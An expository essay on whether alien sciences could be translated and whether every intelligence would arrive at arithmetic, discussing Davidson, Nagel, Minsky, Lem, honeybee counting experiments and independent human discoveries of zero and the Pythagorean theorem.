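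In his essay, Davidson draws the list picture from Kuhn, the historian of science, and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, and then criticises it, although the encyclopedia presents it as his own. Rescher's objection still matters, because someone can believe in different schemes without accepting the version Davidson attacks. Wang argues that relativists should give up both the list picture and the identification of schemes with languages, since each makes their position easier for Davidson to attack.

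Wang also cites Rescher's reply that relativists need not accept translatability as the test of a language. Davidson answers that the alternative tests, organising and fitting, fail or lead back to translation. But Rescher's definition of science by its purposes offers a different kind of test. Suppose observers saw aliens scratch marks on a wall before every rocket launch, and the rocket missed its target whenever a mark was smudged. The observers could reasonably conclude that the marks were calculations, even if they couldn't read any of them.

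The observers would have interpreted something, because they took the aliens to be aiming at a target, but that is a much cruder guess than a translation. Davidson says only that we are unlikely to be able to attribute complex attitudes to someone whose words we can't translate, and wanting to hit a moon is not a very complex attitude. So it seems that observers could know that a civilization had a science while knowing almost nothing about the content of that science.

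### Where the two disagree

Translation between Galen and Pasteur fails only in part, since both could recognise a sheep, a fever and a death. Davidson accepts that one language may have words that no expression in another matches, and says we can make sense of such local failures because translation works well enough around them.

He denies that partial failure of translation gives a clear meaning to the idea of different schemes. If aliens reject a sentence that we accept, we can say that they disagree with us, or that they have a different concept and we have mistranslated them. Nothing forces us to choose one explanation over the other. Rescher's example largely avoids this problem because Galen had nothing to say about bacteria, so there is no disagreement to reinterpret.

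Davidson could call this a difference in vocabulary and Rescher a difference in schemes, but the size of the gap would matter much more than the choice of word to anyone trying to read a message. Davidson's argument puts no definite limit on that gap. An alien could agree with us about most everyday things and still have a physics we couldn't translate at all.

In a parenthesis near the start, he also says that he will neglect cases where translation works better in one direction than the other. Pasteur could explain what Galen meant by a humour, but Galen had no words for a bacterium. Contact with a much older civilization might well be like this. They could understand our textbooks easily, while we could understand only the parts of theirs that resembled ours.

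### Learning without translating

Rescher allows that we might learn an alien science that nobody could explain to us. The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought this sort of position incoherent. He objected that Kuhn and Feyerabend called Galileo's concepts incommensurable with ours and then described them at length. In *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding*, Sankey (1991) answers that translation is a relation between two languages, while understanding is a relation between a person and a language. Bilingual people, for example, can understand both their languages without translating either into the other. Someone could therefore understand a sentence that has no exact equivalent in her mother tongue. In *Translation, Interpretation and Understanding*, Jennings (1988) defends a similar view using examples from anthropology.

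This answers Putnam, but Sankey's main cases are much easier than an alien one. Chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning things were supposed to release, used terms that Sankey thinks cannot be translated into the language of modern chemistry. But they shared an everyday language with their opponents, and both sides could point to the same flask and discuss it. The philosopher Peter Achinstein complained that someone without such help would have to learn a theory by watching its users work in their laboratories. He thought this might be possible but extremely difficult.

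Learning an alien science by radio would be harder still, because nobody could watch the senders at work, and a question sent to M13, the target of the Arecibo message, would take about 25,000 years to arrive. The slow learning Rescher describes seems to need visitors, or at least a message with instructions on which experiments to do.

If someone learned an alien theory, it might soon become translatable, because she could bring the alien words into English and teach them to others, as chemists did with "oxygen". Philosophers have asked whether this always works. *Philosophy and Translatability* (Enos, 2022) discusses Jerrold Katz's principle that anything expressible in one language can be expressed in any other without loss of meaning. Linguists' counterexamples cause severe problems for Katz's exact wording, though a slightly weaker principle may survive. Sankey is willing to grant that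 anything thinkable can be said in any natural language whose speakers can keep adding to it. He calls this trivial, because a language that can take in any new word can express whatever that word expresses.

Much of the disagreement between Davidson and Rescher therefore depends on which English we mean. An alien physics that couldn't be translated into today's English might be translatable into the English of people who had spent a century learning it.

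### Beings with a different logic

A harder case would be aliens who disagreed with us about the rules of reasoning. The logician Gottlob Frege raised it in the foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), where he attacked the idea that the laws of logic describe how human minds happen to work. He said that if they did, and we met beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours, we could only report that their laws held for them and ours for us. Frege would have called their thinking a new kind of madness. He thought the laws of logic are laws of truth, which hold whatever anyone believes, so at least one side would have to be wrong.

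It is hard to say what would show that we had met such beings. Suppose a people join sentences with the word *blik*, which we translate as "and". They accept "it is raining blik it is snowing" whenever it is raining, even if there is no snow, and they never conclude from it that it is snowing. Their reasoning seems irrational until we translate *blik* as "or", which makes it valid. The philosopher W. V. Quine, whose work Davidson drew on, argued that when foreigners seem to break elementary rules of logic, the translator has probably made a mistake.

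Milder differences exist among human mathematicians. Followers of Brouwer, whose views influenced Lincos, do not accept "A or not A" as a general law, because they require a proof of one or the other. But in 1933 Kurt Gödel found a way to rewrite every theorem of ordinary arithmetic as one that they can prove. For example, "A or not A" becomes "A and not A are not both false", which they accept. Mathematicians on the two sides understand each other well despite reasoning differently.

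The philosopher James Conant argued in the early 1990s that Frege's story stops making sense when we try to think it through. Frege also believed that logic is part of what makes something a thought. If so, beings who ignored logic would not be thinking, and their noises could no more contradict our beliefs than a waterfall's could, because contradiction is a logical relation. Frege's beings would have to be logical enough to disagree with us but illogical enough to be mad, and Conant doubts that anything could be both. Following Wittgenstein, he concludes that the words "illogical thought" only seem to describe something, so there is no illogical kind of thinking that our minds are too limited to follow.

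If Conant is right, message designers need not worry about readers whose logic is the opposite of ours, but they should still worry about readers who infer different rules from the same examples. Lincos relies on its readers to infer general rules from a few examples. Logic doesn't require them to do so, so Conant's argument doesn't resolve Umberto Eco's doubts about this kind of inference.

### Limits in the learner

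The limits of the human brain could also make an alien science impossible to translate. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel points out that a person who never gets beyond the mental level of a nine-year-old cannot understand Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. He imagines a whole species like this. We could perhaps translate their language into part of ours, but we could not translate much of ours into theirs. If the rest of us did not exist, Maxwell's equations would still hold, but nobody would be able to understand them. Nagel thinks there are probably other facts that humans are similarly unable to understand.

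He aims this at Davidson, among others. If one of the permanent nine-year-olds suspected that the world contained things none of them could ever grasp, he would be right, even though he could give no example. A philosopher among them who argued, like Davidson, that the idea made no sense would be wrong.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand anything that any mind can. He relies on the fact that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch takes understanding to be a computation that brains perform. On this view, a brain that can create explanations at all can differ from a better one only in speed and memory, and people can add to both, for example with pencil and paper.

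Nagel assumes in his analogy that understanding has levels and that each kind of mind can reach only some of them. Deutsch would say there is only one threshold and we have crossed it. The example of the nine-year-olds can't settle this, because ordinary nine-year-olds grow up to learn physics, and Nagel stipulates that his never will. He shows that the idea of such a limit makes sense, which is enough to answer Davidson, but leaves open whether humans have one.

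Deutsch's argument also has a gap. One of Nagel's nine-year-olds who was good at following instructions could work through every step of a calculation based on Maxwell's equations and still not understand them. Deutsch could reply that she carried out the wrong computation, and would understand the equations if her brain carried out the one that a physicist's does. That may be true, but it might require changing her brain so much that it is no longer clear in what sense she could have understood them all along.

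Even if he is right, "in principle" allows for any amount of time. Suppose an alien theory filled a billion pages and could not be shortened. A person who read a hundred pages a day would need about 27,000 years to finish it. A thousand people could divide it up and finish in 27 years, but each of them would know only a thousandth of it. Humans might then be able to use the theory, and check any page of it, without anyone understanding the whole, even if there is no ceiling of Nagel's kind.

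The civilization in the first section that predicted eclipses from many millions of separate rules is a different case. If its rules have no pattern, they contain no explanation for anyone to grasp. Deutsch's claim is only about explanations, so it doesn't imply that we could make sense of every method that works.

### Lem and contact that never starts

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote several books about humans who meet something alien and fail to understand it. *A Philosophy of First Contact* (Simons, 2021) contrasts them with novels such as Carl Sagan's *Contact*, where communication begins with prime numbers and the aliens turn out to speak English. Lem called the assumption behind such stories "the myth of our cognitive universality", the belief that humans are ready to understand any information.

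In *Solaris* (1961), the alien is an ocean that covers a planet. When scientists lower instruments into it, the ocean rebuilds some of the instruments' parts. The instruments then sometimes record floods of signals and sometimes nothing. The ocean never reacts the same way twice, so the scientists cannot repeat any observation. After many years, the discipline of "solaristics" has produced a huge literature but no undisputed conclusions.

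Davidson's method could not begin here, because an interpreter has to match signals with circumstances, which requires the same signal to recur in similar circumstances. He would say that the scientists have no reason to think the ocean is saying anything. Yet readers of *Solaris* can easily suppose that it has a mind, and the supposition seems meaningful to them. This supports Nagel's side only weakly, since readers also feel that they can imagine travelling back in time and preventing their own birth.

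Contact fails less completely in two of Lem's other novels. In *His Master's Voice*, scientists study what may be a message from the stars but never establish that it is one. The narrator compares their use of it to a savage warming himself at a fire of burning books. In *Fiasco* (1986), the two sides do communicate, although the humans don't know what the aliens look like. They communicate well enough for a human ambassador to land, under an agreement that his ship will bomb the planet if he fails to report back in time. He realises too late that the termite-like mounds around him are the inhabitants, and the ship destroys them.

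Simons thinks Lem goes too far in treating contact as doomed. He holds that neither failure nor success is certain, and that people have to work out which questions to ask before they can look for answers. His best evidence comes from the history of physics. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current moves a compass needle. The historian Friedrich Steinle has argued that physicists at first lacked the concepts to state the new results in general terms. André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday developed some by trying many arrangements of wires and magnets and seeing what happened.

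The comparison also shows why Solaris is so much harder to study. A compass needle near a current does the same thing every time, so Faraday could vary one thing and watch the effect. Anyone who receives a radio signal can at least study a recording of it as often as they like, but cannot vary anything.

### What the arguments rule out

Davidson's argument makes it very hard to defend the claim that we have found a science that makes no sense to us at all. Whatever persuaded us that it was a science, such as rockets that hit their targets, would be something we already understood. Conant's argument makes it similarly hard to say that we have met thinkers whose logic simply contradicts ours.

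Neither argument rules out a science whose central theories no human will ever understand. Its users could share our logic and most of our everyday beliefs, and their textbooks could still be too long for us or depend on experiments we couldn't observe. If Nagel is right, the theories could also be beyond any human brain. The two arguments also don't show that we would notice every science. The creatures on the beach might have been calculating tides, and we might have mistaken their use of pebbles for ordinary animal behavior.

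## Whether every intelligence would arrive at arithmetic

Extraterrestrials might be able to count even if no human could translate their physics, and nearly every interstellar message relies on readers who can count. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky thought that any intelligence would discover exactly the same arithmetic as ours. He argued that there are few simple ideas for a mind to find, whereas people who expect a shared arithmetic usually argue that the laws of nature are the same everywhere.

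### Minsky's search through the simplest machines

Minsky uses "intelligence" to mean the ability to quickly solve hard new problems, such as how to build a spaceship. He gives two reasons why minds with this ability should resemble one another. The first, which he calls economics, is that every mind has limited time, space and materials, and needs symbols for objects, causes and goals to manage these resources. The second, sparseness, is that every mind will meet certain ideas early, because they are much simpler than any other idea that could do the same job. Arithmetic is the only example he works out.

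His evidence comes from Turing machines, imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a long tape of squares, one square at a time. At each step, a fixed list of rules determines what the machine writes, which way it moves and what internal state it enters next, based on its current state and the symbol in the square. Alan Turing described these machines in 1936, and as far as anyone knows, they can carry out any calculation that can be done by a step-by-step method.

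Minsky set out to examine every possible machine, starting with the shortest lists of rules. He didn't get far, because the number of machines grows so fast. In one standard format with two symbols, there are 64 machines with one state, 20,736 with two states and more than 16 million with three.

With his student Daniel Bobrow, he found that the first few thousand machines did only a handful of different things. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did something interesting all made a string of symbols one symbol longer, again and again. Two rules are enough for this. If the square holds a 1, the machine moves right, and if the square is blank, it writes a 1 and moves right. A machine that starts at the left end of three 1s will pass over them and make the string four long, then five, and so on for ever.

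Minsky calls these counting machines A-machines. He expects B-machines, which do something similar to counting but not quite the same, to appear much further down the list. He infers that even the simplest B-machine must be so complicated that a brain would find many A-machines first.

From this he draws the sparseness principle, that when fairly simple processes produce two similar things, the two will tend to be identical. He reasons that very few short lists of rules exist, though each can have endless consequences. Most slight variations on those consequences therefore don't come from any short list of rules.

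He invites readers to test this by inventing a number system that leaves out 4. The numbers then run 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, and 2 + 2 must equal some number, say 5. Then 5, 7 and 9 are even, 5 + 5 is 9, and 6 is prime because nothing divides it except 1 and itself. Every fact about the old 4 is now a fact about 5, every fact about the old 5 is now a fact about 6, and so on, so the inventor has only renamed the numbers.

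Making two numbers equal disrupts arithmetic more. If 139 and 145 are equal, then subtracting 139 from both makes 6 equal to 0, and 4 + 5 equals 3. Minsky grants that mathematicians have uses for such systems, but says they are useless for keeping track of real things.

### How much depends on the choice of machine

Turing's format suits counting well because the tape is divided into separate squares and the machine works in separate steps. Leaving a mark at every step is almost the simplest thing such a machine can do, other than nothing.

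In the early 1980s the physicist Stephen Wolfram surveyed another family of simple programs, 256 rules by which a row of black and white cells changes from one step to the next. Some of these rules lengthen a black stripe by one cell at a time, which is Minsky's counting again. Others behave quite differently. Under one rule, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black and otherwise turns white, and a single black cell grows into a pattern of triangles nested inside triangles. Someone who began with this family would have found counting, but would hardly have concluded that it was the only interesting thing a simple process can do.

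Mathematicians have a way to limit the effect of this choice. In algorithmic information theory, the complexity of an object *x* on a given general-purpose computer is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the computer produce *x*. Write *K*₁(*x*) for its complexity on one computer and *K*₂(*x*) for its complexity on another. According to the invariance theorem, there is a constant *c* such that

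|*K*₁(*x*) − *K*₂(*x*)| ≤ *c* for every *x*.

The proof is that any program for one computer will run on the other with an interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter adds the same number of bits to every program.

The theorem helps least with the simplest processes, which are the ones Minsky's argument is about. If *c* is 1,000 bits, it hardly matters for an object with a complexity of a million bits. But if counting takes 10 bits on one computer and some rival idea takes 200, the theorem still allows counting to take 700 bits on another computer and the rival idea only 50.

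He could answer that a computer on which counting was so awkward would be strange and unlikely to evolve, since almost any mechanism can repeat an action and leave a trace each time. That is plausible, but it is a guess about brains on other planets, and the list of Turing machines was supposed to make such guesses unnecessary.

### From counting to arithmetic

Lengthening a string takes no knowledge of arithmetic, just as a tree needs none to add a ring to its trunk every year. To arrive at arithmetic, a mind would also have to notice that five marks and five fish have something in common, and then think of adding, multiplying and dividing. Minsky calls the counting machines only "early seeds" of these ideas.

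In the 1970s Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that started with ideas about sets, varied them, and kept the variations that its rules rated as interesting. It reached numbers, multiplication and primes. But in 1984 Lenat and John Seely Brown concluded that AM owed much of its success to Lisp, the programming language in which it represented its ideas, because a small change to a piece of mathematics written in Lisp often gives another piece of mathematics.

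The attempt to skip 4 fails because of a theorem that the mathematician Richard Dedekind proved in 1888. It applies to any system with a first item that comes after nothing, in which every item has a next one and no two items have the same next one. You must also be able to reach every item by starting at the first and moving from each item to the next. All such systems have the same structure, whatever their items are. Two civilizations that both count without end must therefore agree about 1,679, even if they disagree, as in Whyte's fables, about which numbers to call "prime".

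Dedekind's proof doesn't show that every intelligence has to count without end. A creature could have only the numbers 1, 2, 3 and "many". For this creature, 2 + 1 is 3, 3 + 1 is many, and many plus anything is many. It can add numbers in any order and get the same result, and it can also multiply. Its system is neither identical to arithmetic nor unthinkably complicated, contrary to Minsky's claim that anything resembling arithmetic must be one or the other. The system is also useful, since a mother with three young can use it to tell when one is missing, though a shepherd with twenty sheep cannot.

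Some humans manage with little exact arithmetic. *Numerical cognition in honeybees enables addition and subtraction* (Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues, 2019) cites research on speakers of Mundurukú, a Brazilian language with no words for large numbers. They could add large quantities approximately, but could not do exact arithmetic beyond about four or five. They have the same brains as everyone else, so a human brain does not seem to be enough for exact arithmetic. It may also take counting words, trade, or some other reason to distinguish nineteen sheep from twenty. Engineers would have such reasons, so this is a much weaker objection to expecting arithmetic from intelligences that build transmitters.

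Minsky calls his own arguments very weak and says they may apply only to the early stages of a mind's evolution, when beings still care about survival, communication and control over the physical world. Beings far beyond that stage might have concerns we could not understand. This is a problem for SETI, since Purcell expected any civilization we hear from to be well ahead of us. But a civilization can lose interest in a subject without losing its knowledge of it, and Minsky suggests that advanced beings would still have to keep track of the space and time they use.

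### A mind with nothing to count

In 1995 the mathematician Michael Atiyah described a case in which the early stages would go differently, imagining a vast, intelligent jellyfish living alone deep in the Pacific. It would feel the motion, temperature and pressure of the water, but unlike Rescher's jellyfish-like creatures, which had a few solid objects and one another, it would never meet a separate object. Atiyah thought that in such a continuum there would be nothing to count, so whole numbers would not arise.

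Atiyah's imagined jellyfish would still experience separate events. Real jellyfish swim by pulsing, and each pulse is distinct from the one before. Waves have crests, and currents break up into whirlpools. Continuous systems also give rise to whole numbers. A stretched string can vibrate in one, two or three sections, but never in two and a half. Atiyah knew this well, because he and Isadore Singer proved a theorem that uses the shape of a space to calculate a whole number associated with the solutions of certain equations on it.

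Minsky answers differently, arguing that aliens who perceived the world as a formless flow, without dividing it into things, would never learn anything. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion possible combinations of them (2⁵⁰), so no scene would ever occur twice. A mind can use past experience only if it picks out parts that recur. This gives the jellyfish a reason to recognise whirlpools, though it could do so without ever counting them.

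The jellyfish might instead have an arithmetic of amounts. Honeybees wander from flower to flower and then fly straight home, so they must somehow combine the distances and directions of the whole trip, though not necessarily by counting. PsyPost's *The biological blueprint of arithmetic* (2023) describes this as the equivalent of algebra and uses it to argue that arithmetic has a biological origin. A jellyfish that combined currents in this way would be something like Narens's reasoners, who could calculate with any quantity but had no general idea of a whole number.

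Atiyah's example makes it believable that a mind could lack whole numbers, but largely because the creature he imagines has no others of its kind. Natural selection acts on populations, so it is hard to see how such a creature could have evolved intelligence, and a creature with parents, rivals or offspring would have something to count.

### Mathematics from the body

The linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez think bodies matter even where there are plenty of objects. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), they argue that people build mathematics out of metaphors taken from physical experience. *Would aliens understand lambda calculus* (Petricek, 2018) explains how this is supposed to work.

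Humans are born with a little arithmetic. In one experiment, babies about six months old watched toys go behind a curtain, and they looked for longer when the wrong number came out. People then extend this small ability by thinking of numbers as collections of things, so they talk about adding 3 to 4 as they would about adding carrots to a soup. It doesn't matter whether the onions or the carrots go in first, and people carry this over to numbers as the rule that *a* + *b* = *b* + *a*. Zero fits this metaphor badly, because a collection with nothing in it is hardly a collection. People get zero from another metaphor, in which numbers are places along a path and zero is where you start.

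Petricek applies this to aliens who live as a swarm in the atmosphere of a gas planet. He expects their mathematics to be very different from ours because, with no firm boundaries around them, they would have no experience of one thing being inside another. But the swarm's members would still have one another to count, though they might be slow to think of sets.

A more general reply to Lakoff and Núñez uses two of their own metaphors for arithmetic, putting things in a heap and walking along a path. These are very different experiences, yet both lead to 2 + 2 = 4. If two unrelated metaphors lead humans to the same arithmetic, a third, unknown to humans, might lead there too, as the sparseness principle predicts.

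People also have a good deal of choice about which experiences to model arithmetic on. Two drops of water can merge into one, but nobody has concluded from this that 1 + 1 = 1. People based their arithmetic on things like pebbles and sheep, which stay separate when put together, and treated raindrops as an exception. Beings in a world of merging drops might have based theirs on drops and treated pebbles as the exception. They would then have had an arithmetic of volumes, in which one litre and one litre still make two.

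### Physics without numbers

If aliens could do physics without numbers, they might never need arithmetic, however easy it was to find. Hartry Field's version of Newton's theory of gravity, which Whiteson described on Mindscape, suggests that they could. Field, who believed that numbers do not exist, published it in *Science Without Numbers* (1980) to show that physicists could manage without them.

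Temperature is a simple example of Field's method. A physicist would normally say that one place is at 10 degrees, another at 20 and a third at 30. Field would say that the second is between the other two in temperature, and that the gap from the first to the second equals the gap from the second to the third. He treats distances, times and the strength of gravity in a similar way, and with enough of these comparisons he can state Newton's law. He also proves that anyone can attach numbers to the comparisons, and that any two ways of doing so differ only in such things as the choice of units. In his view, numbers are a short cut, and any conclusion about the physical world that we reach with them also follows from the comparisons alone.

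That proof also weakens the case for aliens without numbers. Anyone who can compare gaps can lay equal gaps end to end, and will then have a first step, a second and a third. Field's aliens would also be doing arithmetic with small numbers in his logic, even if they didn't call it that. They could express "there are exactly two moons" as "there is a moon, and another moon, and no moon besides these". Likewise, 2 + 2 = 4 becomes a truth of logic: if there are exactly two moons and exactly two suns, and no moon is a sun, there are exactly four things that are moons or suns.

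He also started from Newton's theory, and nobody has discovered a law of physics by his method. In 1982 the philosopher David Malament doubted that the method would extend to quantum mechanics. So physics may not require numbers, but avoiding them would take a physicist a great deal of work.

### Wolfram's larger space

Wolfram's survey of simple programs found more variety than Minsky's, and he draws nearly the opposite lesson about aliens. In *Stephen Wolfram Q&A* (2016) he says that there is a vast universe of possible computations, and that which of them a civilization explores depends on the details of its history. His example is binary numbers, which the ancient Chinese *I Ching* more or less uses but few people cared about until there were computers. He doubts that François Viète, who helped to invent algebra in the sixteenth century, would have seen any point in them. Today they look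 basic, and *A Beacon in the Galaxy* describes them as likely to be universal.

The example is better evidence of different interests than of different concepts. Viète could have learned binary in an afternoon. Thomas Harriot, an English mathematician who studied Viète's algebra, did sums in it around 1600, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz published an account of it in 1703. People kept coming across binary when it had no use, as we would expect with a simple idea if Minsky is right. Binary is also only a way of writing numbers, and a number has the same factors however it is written.

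Wolfram argues in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* that almost any process that is not obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of a human brain. The weather, or a swirling storm on another planet, would then count as an alien intelligence. He thinks that beings who sampled the possible computations differently from us might experience different laws of physics. Translation between them and us would be possible in principle, but perhaps not in practice.

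Minsky had already answered the suggestion that storms and streams might be intelligent, saying there is no sense in using the word if nobody can say how they resemble things we normally call intelligent. A storm doesn't solve problems. Even if Wolfram is right about the weather, SETI researchers are looking for something that builds transmitters. The size of the space also matters less than it seems to, because nobody explores it at random. Any search that builds new ideas out of old ones will spend its early stages among simple ideas, before it reaches the vast variety of complicated ones. Wolfram's view is more convincing for advanced mathematics, where Minsky largely agrees with him, saying that sparseness must fail at some point as ideas become complicated.

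### Honeybees and zero

These arguments all depend on imagined minds, but biologists can study real minds that evolved separately from ours. The best-known experiments are on honeybees, whose last common ancestor with humans lived more than 600 million years ago, according to Popular Science's *Honeybees are surprisingly great at math*.

Number is useful to many animals. *Exploring the Neural Substrates of Number Sense* reports that chimpanzees, hyenas and lionesses attack rival groups mainly when they outnumber them. Bees seem to keep track of how many landmarks they pass. Researchers trained them to find food after a certain number of landmarks, then moved the landmarks. Most of the bees went by the distance they had flown, but *Counting insects* reports that a clear minority went by the number of landmarks. In later laboratory tests, bees could keep track of up to about four landmarks.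 *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee* found a similar limit for shapes on a card, where bees could tell three from four but not four from five.

In *Numerical ordering of zero in honey bees* (2018), the zoologist Scarlett Howard and her colleagues tested whether bees could also rank zero among other numbers. They trained bees on cards with one to six shapes. One group got sugar water for flying to the card with fewer shapes and bitter quinine for flying to the other, and a second group learned the opposite rule. Each group had ten bees, according to Inverse. The researchers then removed the rewards and introduced a blank card. Bees trained to choose fewer shapes chose the blank card over a card with one shape 63 per cent of the time, according to Science News' *Bees join an exclusive crew of animals*. They chose it more often when the other card had four or five shapes, as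 one would expect if they were ranking the cards by number.

Clint Perry, who studies bee cognition, told Smithsonian Magazine that the bees might only have learned how often each kind of card brought a reward. When bees are rewarded for choosing fewer shapes, a card with one shape brings a reward every time it appears beside a fuller one, and the fullest card never does. These reward rates can't directly explain why a bee would prefer a blank card it has never seen before. But the bee might have learned that emptier cards bring rewards more often, and chosen the blank card because it was the emptiest.

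### Adding and subtracting one

The 2019 experiment by Howard and colleagues was harder. Each of 14 bees flew into a Y-shaped maze and saw a card with coloured shapes. In the next chamber, the bee had to choose the card with one more shape if the shapes on the first card were blue, or one fewer if they were yellow. Each bee had 100 training choices, again with sugar and quinine. The first card showed one, two, four or five shapes, never three.

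The number three was reserved for the tests, which used a shape the bees had not seen before and gave no rewards. Each of the 14 bees made ten choices in each of four tests, so every percentage below comes from 140 choices. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

| Three shapes on the first card | Right card | Wrong card | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (add one) | 4 | 5 | 72.1% |
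| Blue (add one) | 4 | 2 | 66.4% |
| Yellow (subtract one) | 2 | 1 | 63.6% |
| Yellow (subtract one) | 2 | 4 | 67.9% |

The bees did better than chance, but a mix of two rules cruder than arithmetic could produce the same results. The first rule, "blue means more, yellow means fewer", gets the second and fourth tests right and the other two wrong. The second, "choose the number closest to the first card", gets the first and third tests right and leaves the bee to guess in the others. A bee that followed the first rule a third of the time and the second rule otherwise would score 67 per cent in every test, close to the real average of 67.5 per cent.

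The training results count against this explanation. In training, the wrong card sometimes had the same number of shapes as the first card, and a bee looking for the closest number would have chosen it. If all the wrong answers came up equally often, bees using the mixture of rules would have scored about 64 per cent, but the bees in Howard, Avarguès-Weber and colleagues (2019), *Achieving arithmetic learning in honeybees and examining how individuals learn*, reached about 80 per cent by the end of training. Including the original number as a wrong answer in the final tests would have made the case much stronger. According to *Quantitative abilities of invertebrates*, the psychologists Samuel Shaki and Martin Fischer made the related complaint that the tests were not demanding enough.

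Howard and colleagues expected each bee to have an "aha" moment, after which it would nearly always be right, but they found no consistent sign of this. They claim only that bees can learn to add and subtract one, and leave open whether bees could learn anything more complex.

### Number or appearance?

A card with more shapes usually looks different in other ways. The experimenters kept the total coloured area the same on every card so that bees could not choose the card with more colour. But if you divide a fixed area into *n* equal circles, the total length of their edges grows with the square root of *n*, so four circles have twice as much edge as one.

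MaBouDi, Barron and colleagues (2021), in *Non-numerical strategies used by bees to solve numerical cognition tasks*, tested whether bees were using such cues. They trained 20 bees with the same kind of cards as in the zero experiment, half to choose more shapes and half to choose fewer. With new shapes, the bees chose correctly 71 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave them cards that all had two shapes, but some had longer edges, wider spacing and more alternation between light and dark. Bees going by number should have had no preference, but about two-thirds of choices followed the visual cues.

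In the last test the cues conflicted with the number, since the cards with two shapes had more total edge than the cards with three. The bees chose by number only 37 per cent of the time, and many of those trained to choose more shapes now chose fewer.

MaBouDi and colleagues also simulated a network of nine nerve cells that responded only to the alternation of light and dark (spatial frequency). It reproduced the main results of the zero experiment, including the choice of the blank card. A blank card has no edges and no alternation, so it ranks lowest on those measures as well as on number. The researchers do not conclude that no animal has a sense of number. They recommend tests that combine different senses, and mention monkeys that could match a series of shapes and musical tones, which have little in common except how many there are, to a card with the same total number of squares.

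Howard's group and several others replied in 2026. Zanon, Vallortigara and colleagues (2026), in *Stimuli that fit*, point out that bees have coarse vision and that earlier analyses left out the low spatial frequencies it depends on. They recalculated how the cards would look to a bee. ScienceAlert's *Bees actually can count, new study suggests* explains that, seen this way, a card with more shapes does not consistently have more visible detail. Zanon and colleagues conclude that the bees were responding to number.

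This is a good answer to the nine-cell model, which relied on spatial frequency alone. It is less clearly an answer to the last test, in which bees chose two shapes over three when the edges and spacing favoured two. The bees may have a real sense of number but ignore it when an easier cue is available. Humans do this too. MaBouDi and colleagues cite a study in which irrelevant visual cues explained half of the variation in how adults compared sets of dots.

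### Bees as a stand-in for aliens

Howard and the physicist Andrew Greentree propose treating bees as a model of an alien intelligence. In Monash Lens' *Can we use bees as a model of intelligent alien life*, they argue that mathematics may be a good basis for a universal language if two species as different as bees and humans can both do it. They say a creature that can add and subtract one could in theory represent every natural number. They also ask whether different species would approach mathematics differently, like dialects of a language.

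Bees are a better test than an imaginary jellyfish because they are real animals, with fewer than a million nerve cells in their brains. But they share our planet and live among flowers, petals and other bees, so studying them can't show what a mind would do with nothing to count. A survey of animals on Earth also can't rule out an exception elsewhere. Wilson (2004), in *Mathematics for aliens*, illustrates this limit with sheep, since the next one may be black however many white ones you find.

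The step from adding one to having all the natural numbers is also much larger than "in theory" suggests. The experiment never went above five, and a creature that counts "1, 2, 3, many" can add one without having the idea that there is always another number.

The bees did not arrive at arithmetic by themselves. Humans chose the problem, made the cards, and gave the bees sugar for right answers and quinine for wrong ones until they had learned the rule. The experiments are therefore encouraging evidence only that a very different brain can learn a little of our arithmetic. The readers of an interstellar message would have a harder task than the bees, because the sender could not show them which of their answers were right.

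## What the history of human science shows about inevitability

The Babylonians and the Maya developed arithmetic and predicted eclipses without knowing of each other. Human history is the only record of inquirers working even partly apart, so both inevitabilists and contingentists appeal to it. Inevitabilists think that any science as successful as ours would have reached much the same results, while contingentists think that an equally successful science could have had quite different content.

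The best evidence comes from the Americas, whose peoples had the least contact with Eurasia. The anthropologist Ben Finney and the historian Jerry Bentley, writing in NASA's *Archaeology, Anthropology and Interstellar Communication* (2015), say that people began to settle the Americas some 20,000 or more years ago. Intensive farming, cities and writing appeared there long afterwards, and most scholars think they developed independently of Eurasia. Swartz argues that such breakthroughs need not happen at all, and points to societies that never had writing or the wheel. He is right that no particular society had to make them, but if people in both hemispheres invented writing separately, its invention can't have been a freak event.

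### Zero, right-angled triangles and infinite series

In our notation, a digit's value depends on its position, so we need a way to mark an empty place. Otherwise 25 and 205 would look alike. Babylonian scribes used a base-sixty notation of this kind from about 2000 BC, but they began to mark empty places regularly only in the last few centuries BC. Maya scribes had a zero too. Two monuments at Uaxactun in Guatemala bear the date 8, 16, 0, 0, 0 (AD 357). The places are worth 144,000, 7,200, 360, 20 and 1 days, so the date is 1,267,200 days after the start of the Maya count.

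Our zero comes from India, where Brahmagupta gave rules for calculating with it in 628. Indian mathematicians may have got the idea of marking an empty place from Babylon, through Greek astronomers, but the Maya cannot have got it from there.

People in both hemispheres used a sign for zero, but they may not have shared the same concept of it. Brahmagupta treated zero as a number, stating, for example, that any number multiplied by zero is zero. No surviving Maya text does this, and the scribes, who mostly wanted to record dates, may have thought of their sign as marking a completed period. Many other people had no zero. The Romans ran an empire with numerals that had no place values, and Swartz notes that their eight (VIII) is four times as long as their hundred (C). Zero therefore seems likely to occur to anyone who uses place values for long enough, but a civilization may never adopt place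 values.

At least four mathematical traditions include the theorem that the squares of the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle add up to the square of the longest.

| Tradition | Approximate date | How the theorem appears |
|---|---|---|
| Babylonia | 1800 BC | Scribes calculate diagonals and list sides that fit the rule |
| India | 800–500 BC | Priests use it to lay out altars with ropes |
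| Greece | 300 BC | Euclid proves it from axioms |
| China | First century AD, or earlier | Astronomers use it to calculate distances; Liu Hui justifies it in 263 by cutting up squares and rearranging the pieces |

These traditions were less isolated from each other than the Eastern and Western hemispheres were. The Greeks learned a good deal from Babylon, and historians cannot rule out contact between Babylon and India. No known text from the Americas before Columbus states the theorem, but this is weak evidence that it was unknown there, because only four Maya books survive.

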